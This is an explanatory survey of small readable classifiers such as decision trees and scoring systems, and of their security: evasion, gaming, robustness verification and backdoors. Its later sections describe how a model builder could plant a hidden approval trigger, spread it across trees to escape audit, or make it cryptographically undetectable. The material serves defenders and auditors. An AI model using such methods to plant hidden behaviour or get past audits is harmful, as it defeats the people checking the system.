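# Interpretability and Security in Decision Trees and Other Small, Readable Classifiers

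## Small readable classifiers and the ways they are attacked

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that puts each new case into a category. For example, it might label a loan application "approve" or "refuse", or a defendant "high risk" or "low risk". Many classifiers contain thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can follow by eye how they produce an answer, but others are small enough to fit on an index card. Researchers in interpretable machine learning build these small classifiers mostly for decisions about which people may demand reasons. Security researchers study how a classifier behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail. Small classifiers matter to both fields because an owner can check a small classifier far more thoroughly than a large one, and so can anybody who wants to get round it.

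### Trees, rule lists and scoring systems

A decision tree tests one feature of a case at each step, follows the branch that fits, and ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, define the ordinary kind as one in which each test compares a single feature with a single threshold. Suppose that a lender decides on small loans with a tree of four leaves:

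- Two or more missed payments: refuse.
- Otherwise, debt at most 40% of income: approve.
- Otherwise, 24 months or more in the current job: approve.
- Otherwise: refuse.

An applicant with one missed payment, debts at 45% of her income and 18 months in her job reaches the last leaf, and the lender refuses her. A leaf region is the set of inputs that reach one leaf. In an ordinary tree it is a box, defined by a range for each feature. Her box contains every applicant with at most one missed payment, debts above 40% of income and fewer than 24 months in the job. The four boxes cover every possible applicant and never overlap, which helps make exact verification of a tree practical.

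A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. It is equivalent to a one-sided tree, in which every test has at least one branch that ends immediately in a leaf (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026, *Falling Trees*). The loan tree has this shape, so it is also a rule list, with three rules and a default. Rule lists often combine several conditions in one rule ("over 70 and with chest pain"), where a tree would need several tests.

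A scoring system is a linear classifier with a few small integer weights; the user adds up the ones that apply and compares the total with a threshold. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a screening rule for sleep apnoea as an example. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40, and loses 6 for being female. A patient who scores above 1 is referred for a diagnostic test. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she is referred; without hypertension she would score −2 and would not be.

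Doctors used such scores long before anyone learned them from data. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (Ustun, Tracà and Rudin, 2014) cites CHADS2, which uses five features, each weighted 1 or 2, to rate the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Physicians appear to have set those weights by judgement. A later version meant to improve the score performed worse, which Ustun and colleagues take as a warning against building predictive models by hand.

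### Why people want sparse models

A model is sparse if it uses few features and few rules, so that a person can read all of it. Learning algorithms get there by putting a price on size. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the aim as minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where size can be the number of leaves and λ is the accuracy that the owner would give up to have one leaf fewer. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 past loans, a fifth leaf on the loan tree would have to correct at least ten more of them. Finding the best tree under such an objective is computationally hard. Older algorithms therefore build trees greedily, one split at a time, and never go back to fix a bad split. On Monk 2, a classic test dataset, Rudin and colleagues show a tree from CART, a greedy method of 1984, with 16 leaves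 and 69.4% accuracy on new cases. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the optimum, produced a tree with 9 leaves and 73.2%. So a sprawling tree may be a symptom of poor search and tell us little about how complicated the problem is.

The case for using sparse models in decisions about credit, bail or benefits is largely that people can catch mistakes. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict new arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and she calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all completed surveys contain at least one error. If errors are independent, the share is about 73% for 130 entries and 3% for the loan tree's three features. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. They would probably notice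 the omission in a four-line model.

*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) distinguishes the size of a model from decision sparsity, which is roughly the number of features that would have to change to reverse one person's outcome. The person being judged may care about this narrower measure. For the applicant above, the number is one, because either lower debts or six more months in the job would reverse the decision. Somebody with three missed payments, debts at 50% of income and a new job would need two changes.

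### Whether a small model gives up accuracy

Rudin argues that on tabular data, where each column means something by itself, readable models often match opaque ones such as neural networks and tree ensembles (many trees whose outputs the system combines). She compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules match the best opaque models learned from data.

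A 2018 credit-scoring competition provides better evidence. The scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and explained black boxes on the FICO data, and an interpretable entry won one of the prizes. That entry was an additive model, which sums separate functions of the features, so the result is stronger evidence for readable credit models in general than for very small trees.

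Why should a simple model do so well? Rudin's explanation turns on the Rashomon set: all models of a given kind whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. The idea goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it, for a family of models F with best member f̂ and tolerance ε, as

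R(ε) = { f in F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε }

where obj is the error on the training data plus any penalty for size. The tolerance typically corresponds to a drop of 1–3% in accuracy. Suppose the lender's best tree misclassified 12% of past loans and the lender would accept two points more. Leaving the size penalty aside, every tree with an error of up to 14% would then belong to the set, including trees that test quite different things, such as years at the current address in place of months in the job.

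When the set is large, it probably contains complicated models that some simpler model approximates closely, and that simpler model is then also in the set. This argument concerns only whether a simple model exists, and doesn't guarantee that it is as small as four leaves or that anyone can find it in reasonable time. Rudin and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that if several different kinds of model are trained and perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

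Critics often object that the case for small, readable models depends on the task, and Rudin and colleagues concede much of this. They write that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy, and that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text. Even on tabular data, threshold tests can be inefficient. Upadhya and Cohen constructed a toy dataset with two features on which an ordinary tree needs six splits, while a tree whose nodes can apply a curved function to a feature needs two. If risk rises, falls and rises again as one feature increases, an ordinary tree has to split on that feature repeatedly, which makes the tree harder to read. A lender with a few meaningful columns of data has good reason to use a sparse model, though it won't always be the better choice. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help settle the question in each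 case by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were.

### Attackers and their means

How much a readable model helps a dishonest user depends on that user's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks every designer of a defence to state their assumptions about all three, which together form a threat model.

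A loan applicant who attacks a lender's classifier wants to turn a refusal into an approval, not the reverse. Similarly, a malware author gains nothing when a detector blocks a harmless program. Other attackers want the model itself or the records used to train it. A taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attacks that cause wrong decisions (integrity), expose the model or its training data (privacy), or make the service unavailable (availability).

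An attacker with white-box access sees the model's complete structure and parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. An attacker whose access falls between these may train a substitute model on similar data, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real model, where it often works too. NIST counts knowledge of the training data as part of a white-box attack. For published trees, a narrower definition that covers only the model is more useful, because an attacker who already had the training data would have no need to recover it.

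Capability means which features the attacker can change, and at what cost. Research on images usually permits any change within a small distance of the original. The minimal adversarial perturbation is then the smallest change that alters the model's decision; for an input x, a classifier f and a distance D, its size is

min D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Plain distance is a poor measure of how hard it is to change a loan application, since months and percentage points have no common unit. The refused applicant could repay debts worth 5% of her income (2,000 on a salary of 40,000), wait six months, or claim months she never worked. A missed payment is much harder to change because it is recorded in a credit bureau's file. Carlini and colleagues admit that distance-based threat models match real threats badly, but defend these models as a minimum standard because a system that fails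 against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

Evasion is changing an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, as when a loan applicant moves a debt into a relative's name for the week of the application. Gaming is changing a measured feature to get a better decision without changing what the feature should indicate, as when someone stays on a friend's payroll for two years without working. The same trick can be both evasion and gaming, but paying off the debt for good is neither. Model extraction rebuilds a hidden model from its outputs or from traces of its execution. Training-data recovery uses a released model to recover the records of people it was trained on. A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model work incorrectly on rare trigger inputs and normally on all others, for example by always approving an insider's applications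 for one unusual amount.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except its key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, arguing that no one can reasonably expect a defence to stay secret. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) draws on the classic design principles for secure computer systems to reach a similar conclusion, that concealment has limited benefits and motivated attackers get round it.

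Carlini and colleagues define a legitimate secret as one that the defender can easily replace after a leak and that nobody can extract by querying the system. The 40% threshold is the most obvious candidate in the loan tree, but it meets neither condition. Someone can find it to the nearest percentage point in about seven tries by submitting applications with a clean payment record and no time in the job, varying only the debt and halving the range each time. The lender also cannot replace 40% with a random number, as it could with a leaked password, because the threshold came from the repayment record of past borrowers and most other numbers would mean worse lending.

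The Rashomon set makes it a little easier to replace a model under attack. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an institution can switch to another near-optimal model without retraining. They also find that each further model an attacker sees reveals more about the training data, which is a drawback of switching. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) instead proposes a classifier that applies a transformation based on a secret key, with every other detail public. The scheme requires that the attacker never see the classifier's internal variables, and an applicant could not read a tree that works on scrambled inputs.

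Some owners conclude that their model should stay hidden, but Rudin doubts that this makes sense in general. She argues that if people can game a published rule, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. In her credit score example, raising one's score should mean becoming more creditworthy. She also points out that a proprietary model that is too sparse is easy to reverse-engineer, which gives its vendor a reason to make it complicated.

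Once the loan tree is public or has leaked, the lender's auditor and an applicant with a relative willing to help can read the same four lines. The auditor can use them to prove what the tree will decide for every possible applicant, while the applicant can use them to find the easiest way to get approved. Hsu and colleagues describe a single sparse model as private and stable but fragile under attack, which suggests that seeing the whole model does not help every attacker equally. The central question about such models is how much this access helps each side, and whether the lender can reduce the applicant's advantage while keeping the auditor's.

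## Proving what a tree will do

An auditor can prove claims about all possible applicants by checking the loan tree's four boxes. No box marked "refuse" contains anyone with a clean payment record and debts of at most 40% of income, so the tree never refuses such a person. Comparing the boxes in pairs also shows that paying off debt never turns an approval into a refusal.

Security researchers mostly study one input at a time and look for the minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change to that input that changes the classifier's output. An attacker who cannot make a change that large is certain to fail. Finding it takes a few subtractions for a single tree, but the problem is NP-complete for common neural networks, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows.

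### Distance to the nearest different decision

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, set out the procedure. A program starts at the top of the tree with a box that has no limits, and each test on the way down cuts the range of one feature. The box that remains at a leaf is the leaf region. The program then takes an input x and a leaf with a different decision, and works out how far each feature has to move to get inside the box. If the box's range for feature t runs from l to r, the distance is

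0 if x_t is within the range, x_t − r if it is above, and l − x_t if it is below

The largest of these distances is the change needed to reach that leaf. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest such change over all leaves with a different decision.

Consider an applicant with no missed payments, debts at 43% of income and 10 months in her job, whom the lender refuses.

| Leaf region | Decision | Change needed to reach it |
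|---|---|---|
| Two or more missed payments | Refuse | Irrelevant (same decision) |
| At most one missed payment, debt at most 40% | Approve | 3 points less debt |
| At most one missed payment, debt above 40%, 24 months or more in job | Approve | 14 more months |
| At most one missed payment, debt above 40%, under 24 months in job | Refuse | None (she is here) |

The refusal becomes an approval if she owes 3 points less or stays 14 months longer. These are the only ways to reverse it, because no other leaf in the tree gives approval. Chen and colleagues' method also works for any choice of permitted range for each feature, so it can identify features that make no difference to a particular person. The number of missed payments is such a feature here, since no change to it alone will get her the loan.

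The running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. That product is 7 × 3 = 21 for the loan tree and 50,000 for a tree with 1,000 nodes and 50 features, which is still trivial for a computer. A faster version keeps a single box and updates one range at each test, so its running time depends only on the number of nodes.

### What counts as a small change

Whether 3 points of debt is a smaller change than 14 months in the job depends on how the features are scaled. In those units the debt change is smaller, but if the lender records time in years, 14 months becomes 1.17 and the job change is smaller. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which removes the units, but the result still depends on the range chosen for each feature. If debt runs from 0 to 100% and time in the job from 0 to 20 years, the two changes are 0.030 and 0.058. If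 the job scale runs to 40 years instead, the job change falls to 0.029, just below the debt change.

A better measure is how much the change costs the attacker. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) treats distance as a stand-in for this cost and allows a different weight for each feature. The applicant, who earns 40,000, needs 1,200 to pay off 3 points of debt. If a false employment record costs her 200, it is cheaper to attack the job feature, whatever units the features are measured in.

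The measure must also combine changes to several features. An applicant with three missed payments, 43% debt and 10 months in the job needs two fewer missed payments and 3 points less debt. Researchers may use the largest single change (L∞, here 3), the sum of the changes (L1, here 5) or the number of features changed (L0, here 2). *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking a single tree is equally easy under all of these.

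The auditor's proof that no change smaller than 3 points or 14 months will get the applicant accepted also shows the applicant the smallest changes that will. Kantchelian and colleagues pose the problem from the attacker's side, as a search for the optimal evasion.

### Why many trees are harder

A tree ensemble adds up the values of the leaves that an input reaches, one leaf in each tree. A hundred trees with four leaves each allow 4^100 combinations of leaves, about 10^60. Most of these combinations are impossible because no input can meet the conditions for all hundred leaves, but a program has to find out which.

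Kantchelian and colleagues proved that verifying tree ensembles is NP-complete by showing how to turn any 3-SAT problem, a famous hard problem, into an ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables in turn. The one path that makes the clause false ends in a leaf with a value of minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf has a value of 1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all gets a total of 13, while an input that breaks even one gets at most 12 − 13 = −1. A fast general method for deciding whether such an ensemble ever gives a positive total would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

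That result concerns the worst case, which a lender with few features may never encounter. Chen and colleagues show that the time needed to check K trees exactly, with up to n leaves each and d features, grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. For a hundred four-leaf trees using the lender's three features, the second figure is 800^3, or about 500 million, which a computer can easily handle.

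A scoring system that gives points for passing cut-offs is an ensemble, a sum of trees with one split each. Wang and colleagues found that such sums are easy to check if the attacker's limit is on the largest single change or on the number of features changed. If the limit is on the sum of the changes, the problem becomes NP-complete, because the attacker has to choose which changes to make without exceeding the limit. This hardly matters in a scoring system with small integer weights, since a program only has to record the smallest total change needed to reach each possible score.

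Rule lists can also be hard to verify. Suppose that every rule in a long list has three conditions and ends in refusal, with approval as the default. An applicant gets the loan only by failing at least one condition in every rule, so checking whether the list ever approves anyone is a 3-SAT problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports that decision lists and sets also fare much worse than trees for explanations, even though they look simpler. The earlier loan list avoids this problem because each of its rules has one condition, and any list that fits on an index card is short enough to check by brute force.

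*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) notes that, even for a single tree, it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the others. It adds that most other explanation problems become tractable once the number of trees is small and fixed.

### Exact search and safe bounds

Kantchelian and colleagues use integer programming to get an exact answer about an ensemble. A solver minimises an objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each test in the ensemble has one of these 0-or-1 variables. The constraints keep the tests consistent (debt below 40% implies debt below 45%), select exactly one leaf in each tree, and require the leaf values to add up to a different decision. The solver searches for the input that minimises the objective while meeting all the constraints.

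Verification can be quick or impractically slow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that it took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with the size of the model. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues ran a solver on an ensemble they had trained to resist evasion, and it was still searching after a day.

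Chen and colleagues compute a lower bound on the distance instead. Their program first checks whether an attack would succeed if the attacker could reach the worst leaf within range in every tree at once, even if the boxes of those leaves do not overlap. If not, the input is safe within that range. Otherwise the program merges the trees in small groups, discards the combinations whose boxes do not overlap, and repeats the check. The owner can stop at any point with a distance that is guaranteed safe, though perhaps shorter than the true one. On HIGGS, a physics dataset, the solver took 68 minutes per input, while this program took 1.3 seconds and gave a bound that was 79% of the true distance. Across nine datasets, the bounds for ordinarily trained ensembles were between 66% and 100% of the true distance.

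Trial attacks err in the opposite direction, since a failed attack does not prove that no attack exists. On a spam dataset, an attack that only queried the model needed changes averaging 0.027 to alter its predictions, on features scaled from 0 to 1. The exact minimum averaged 0.00076, about 35 times smaller. On a breast-cancer dataset, the gap was only 5%. An owner who tests a model with query attacks may greatly overestimate its robustness, and an attacker with white-box access and a solver can sometimes do much better than one who can only submit inputs. A query attack designed for trees might close part of the gap.

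### Ensembles built to be checked

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) changes the model instead of the checking method. An ensemble is hard to check when its trees test the same feature at nearby thresholds. Say a feature has the value 11 and an attacker can move it by up to 2. One tree errs if the value drops to 10, and another errs if it rises above 12. The attacker can fool either tree but not both at once, so a program can't just check each tree separately and add up the results.

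In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the most an attacker can change a feature. Changing one feature can therefore affect only one tree. A verifier finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size, and checks whether enough of them fit within the attacker's limits to change the majority vote. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues checked a whole test set of handwritten digits in 129 seconds. SILVA, a leading verifier for ordinary ensembles, could not reach a result for 166 images in its own test, even with ten minutes per image.

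The restriction usually lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, but the drop was larger for large ensembles facing strong attackers. The table gives the results for 101 trees and the largest perturbation tried on each dataset. Robustness here is the share of test cases that the model gets right and the attacker cannot flip.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
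|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.96 | 0.92 | about 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Digit images | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Malware | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Web spam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On web spam, the owner gives up 9 points of accuracy for one point of robustness and a fast proof, which looks like a poor trade. The restriction prevents trees from reusing the same thresholds on the same few important features, as ordinary forests do. The restriction would hurt the lender badly. If attackers can shift debt by 3 points, at most 17 trees could use a debt threshold between 0 and 100% of income, and the lender has only two other features, whereas all four datasets in the table have more than 250 features.

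Boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, reduces the loss of accuracy. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) found no loss on three of these datasets when the attacker's limit was on the largest single change, and a loss of at most 3 points under the other two measures. Checking takes linear time in the first case. It remains NP-hard in the others, because an attack that uses little of the allowed change may move the total score only slightly, and the attacker again has to choose how to divide the allowed change. The program still checked 500 inputs in eight seconds or less.

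### Cases near the test cases

Robustness figures like those in the table depend on which cases are in the test set. Suppose attackers can hide up to 3 points of debt. A refused applicant at 43.5% counts as robust because she would have to hide 3.5 points to be approved. If the test set had contained someone at 42.9% instead, that case would have counted as a failure.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, propose a stricter measure called resilience. A classifier is resilient on an input if it is robust there and no attack can change its decision on any input in a small neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood includes all inputs within one point of debt, the classifier is robust but not resilient on the applicant at 43.5%, and it is resilient on one at 44.5%.

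To verify this, their program finds every region of the input space where an attack could change the decision, without using any test data. For the loan tree and this attacker, the vulnerable refusals are those with at most one missed payment, under 24 months in the job, and debt above 40% and up to 43%. A test case is resilient if the model is robust on it and its neighbourhood overlaps none of these regions. The analysis took less than a second for single trees up to 15 levels deep. For ensembles it is approximate and conservative, and the time rose from seconds for 9 trees to about 16 minutes for 17.

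Resilience, the stricter measure, can reverse a comparison between two trees. On breast-cancer data, Calzavara and colleagues compared an ordinary tree with one trained to resist attack, both with a depth limit of five. The specially trained tree scored higher on robustness (94.1% against 91.1%) but lower on resilience (79.3% against 87.4%). For both trees, the researchers found actual neighbouring inputs on which attacks succeeded as often as the resilience scores implied, so the analysis was not overly cautious. The size of the neighbourhood is a matter of judgement, however, and a larger one always lowers the score.

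Any tree that splits on debt will treat two people on either side of the threshold differently, so an owner who demands that no attack succeed anywhere is effectively banning the use of debt. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) makes the same point about continuous features in general and relaxes the requirement. For a lender, the useful figure is probably the number of real applicants close enough to the threshold for an attack to succeed.

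### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the model and attacker specified in it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested how far such a proof is from general security, using detectors that label network traffic as harmless or as an attack. The assumed attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, typically by up to about a factor of two. An integer program certified that a random forest would still detect at least 99.8% of known attacks, and a boosted ensemble 100.0% after rounding.

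Zaro then retrained the detectors, leaving out one family of attacks at a time, and tested them on the omitted family. The average detection rate fell to 76.2% for the random forest and 40.2% for the boosted ensemble. The certificates were correct, but a new kind of attack may not resemble a slightly altered version of a familiar one. Nor could the certificates be used to predict that the boosted ensemble would do so much worse than the random forest.

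The loan tree has a similar gap between what the auditor can prove and what the lender wants to know. The auditor can prove that the tree refuses anyone with a recorded debt of 43% and less than 24 months in the job. The auditor can't tell from the tree whether the record is true, or whether people with debts of 40% repay more often than people with 43%, because those are facts about borrowers. The tree still behaves as proved when an applicant gets her loan by moving 1,200 of debt into a relative's name.

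## Finding hidden behaviour in a tree

An auditor can prove only the properties she thinks to check. Suppose the contractor who built the loan tree added a rule just before the final refusal that approves any remaining applicant who requests exactly 7,315. This is a backdoor, and the contractor can sell the number to people the lender would otherwise refuse.

Anyone reading a four-leaf tree would notice a rule about an amount as odd as 7,315. Few people would read a 1,000-leaf tree that closely, and testing it on past applications won't reveal the rule if nobody ever asked for that amount. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can still detect the trigger, the input that sets off the backdoor, at the moment somebody uses it.

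### A game with a random trigger

They treat the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f and a distribution D, which says how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored model f* of the same kind. It must disagree with f at the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
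4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole model but has no second model to compare it with, and the attacker knows her method in advance. A class of models is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins at least a 1 − δ fraction of the time against every attacker. The defender has to judge only the input she is given, which is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor anywhere. This would suit a lender who can hold back a suspicious application for human review.

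The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would take any two models that differ on one rare input and present either one as the honest model. The attacker also has to choose f before learning the trigger. In a class of models that each approve exactly one input, an attacker who knew the trigger first could pick an f that approves only the trigger and an f* that approves only some other random input. The defender would then always receive a model that approves one random input, along with an unrelated input to check, and she could only guess which model she had.

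### Why the trigger lands in a deep leaf

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. They assume that an input is a string of yes/no answers and that every string is equally likely. The depth of a leaf is the number of different features the tree tests on the way to it.

A leaf at depth 20 receives one input in 2^20, or about one in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves that deep together receive at most 1,000/1,048,576 of all inputs, or about 0.1%, so an ordinary input almost never reaches one.

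The trigger almost always does. Say it reaches a leaf at depth d in the honest tree and a leaf at depth d* in the backdoored one. The two leaves give opposite decisions, so the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and not only on the trigger. At most d + d* answers define this overlap, so it contains at least 2^−(d + d*) of all inputs. The attacker may not exceed ε, which means that

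2^−(d + d*) ≤ ε, or equivalently d + d* ≥ log2(1/ε)

With ε = 2^−40, about one input in a trillion, the two depths must add up to at least 40. The attacker chose the honest tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so for that tree the trigger is an ordinary random input. With a probability of at least 99.9%, it lands at depth 19 or less in the honest tree and therefore at depth 21 or more in the backdoored tree. A defender who rejects every input that lands at depth 20 or more will wrongly reject at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs and miss at most 0.1% of triggers.

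In general, a tree with s leaves is defendable with an error of at most δ if ε is below δ²/s². The guarantee weakens quickly if the attacker is allowed a larger ε. With ε = 2^−20, about one input in a million, the two depths need only add up to 20, so both could be 10. Leaves normally have that depth in a balanced tree with about 1,000 leaves, so the trigger need not stand out.

### Real applicants and chosen triggers

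Leaf depth can mislead when the inputs are loan applications rather than coin flips. An ordinary tree can isolate the amount 7,315 with two tests, "above 7,314" and "at most 7,315", so the planted leaf is only two levels deeper than the leaf it came from. Depth can also raise false alarms. If a tree with no planted behaviour tests twenty different debt thresholds in a row, applicants with very high debts pass all twenty and land in a deep leaf, even though such applicants may be quite common.

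The share of applicants who reach a leaf is a better measure than its depth. If the features are independent yes/no answers, even if some answers are more common than others, the proof still works with this share in place of depth. This is because, if any input can reach both of two leaves, the share of applicants who reach both is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. This can fail for numerical features such as debt. If one leaf takes debts of up to 41% of income and the other takes debts above 40%, each may hold about half of all applicants while very few reach both. Christiano and colleagues say that their argument needs at least independence, though they suspect that similar checks would work more widely. Borrowers' features are not independent, since people with missed payments tend to have more debt.

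The lender can still count how many past applications reached each leaf. Ordinary learning algorithms create a leaf only where they have training cases, so a leaf with none suggests that somebody edited the tree by hand. A contractor who expects this check could add a few fake loans of 7,315 to the training records.

The random trigger is just as unrealistic, because the contractor would choose the amount himself. Suppose the honest tree applies a chain of 40 tests to catch one rare pattern of fraud, refuses applicants who match all 40, and approves everyone else. If the contractor deletes the chain, he changes the decision for one input in 2^40, and the depth check would not detect the change because the backdoored tree is shorter than the honest one. In the game this attack almost always fails, because a random trigger almost never matches the fraud pattern.

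*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game with the opposite restriction, where the attacker may choose particular inputs but not the distribution. A defence still exists for every task whose models have bounded VC dimension, a limit on their complexity that is explained below. So restricting the attacker to a random trigger is not the only way to make defence possible.

### Rules spread over many trees

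An attacker can hide a rule more thoroughly in a forest that decides by majority vote. With 101 trees, he needs to edit only 51, and two extra tests in the right places are enough for each. He can also divide the rule's conditions among the trees so that no single tree contains the whole rule. If the secret profile is a loan of 7,315 and exactly 13 months in the job, 26 trees could check only the amount and 25 only the months. An applicant who matches both conditions gets the votes of all 51 edited trees, and therefore the loan. An applicant who matches only one gets at most 26 extra votes, which matters only if the vote was already close.

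Planting such a rule takes polynomial time, but extracting an unknown one is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ensembles. An auditor who finds an unusual test in one tree still has to work out which combinations of leaves produce the hidden decision.

Extraction can still work. Trigger inputs tend to reach combinations of leaves that no clean training case reaches, so a program can pick out suspicious inputs first and give a solver only those. In experiments, this method recovered the planted rules accurately when the attacker had edited the trees directly, but less accurately when the attacker had retrained them on doctored examples. Extraction also took much longer than planting the rules. Pruning the trees on clean data left most of the planted behaviour in place. With only a few features, an exact search remains practical, as it does for verification.

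### What richer models can hide

The depth check works because a tree's path lists every condition an input had to meet. A Boolean formula, which combines yes/no inputs with AND and OR gates, may not make its conditions so explicit. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which looking for a gate that receives a combination of values random inputs would rarely produce fails.

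The honest formula in the example is "x_n AND x_{n−1}". With four inputs, the backdoored one is

((x1 OR x4x2) x2 OR x4x3) x3

where writing two terms side by side means AND. Multiplying it out gives x1x2x3 OR x4x3. This differs from the honest x4x3 on a single input, 1110. The same pattern with 40 inputs makes a formula that is wrong on one input in 2^40. Yet every gate receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight. The rare event is that the running result is 1 while the last input is 0, and no gate receives those two values together. After multiplying out, the rare part (x1x2x3) is plain to see, so a defender might have to rewrite a formula before checking it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for all formulas of reasonable size.

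A slower defence works for many kinds of model. The defender labels random inputs with the model she received and trains a new model on them. She repeats this several times and takes the new models' majority vote on the suspicious input. If the vote differs from the received model's output, she rejects the input. The defence works because the training samples are small enough to usually miss the few inputs on which the backdoored model is wrong.

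With unlimited computing time, this succeeds if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the class can label in every possible way. The proof bounds the error at 15dε, so if d = 10,000 and ε is one in a billion, the error is at most 0.015%. The defence also runs in polynomial time for any class that can be learned efficiently.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a circuit that computes random-looking answers from a secret key, and flips its answer at the trigger. He then removes from the key whatever would reveal the honest answer there, and runs the circuit through an obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart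 the rewritten versions of two circuits that behave identically. A defender who has the trigger and the complete circuit can then detect the backdoor only negligibly better than by guessing.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider the auditor's harder task of inspecting a model before anybody has used a trigger. Their example is also a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm then secretly tells paying customers which small details of their application to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

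Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a check to the classifier that looks for a valid signature hidden in the application's details. An auditor who can only submit inputs has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differ. This is a weak threat to the loan tree, since anybody reading the model would see the added check, and an application of three short numbers has little room for a signature.

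The second construction withstands an auditor with white-box access. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on top of randomly generated features. The firm follows the training procedure on the bank's data but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. Telling the two apart would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than one against an auditor who can only query the model, because an auditor who sees the whole model can run all the same tests.

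The white-box result is also narrower in scope. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner.

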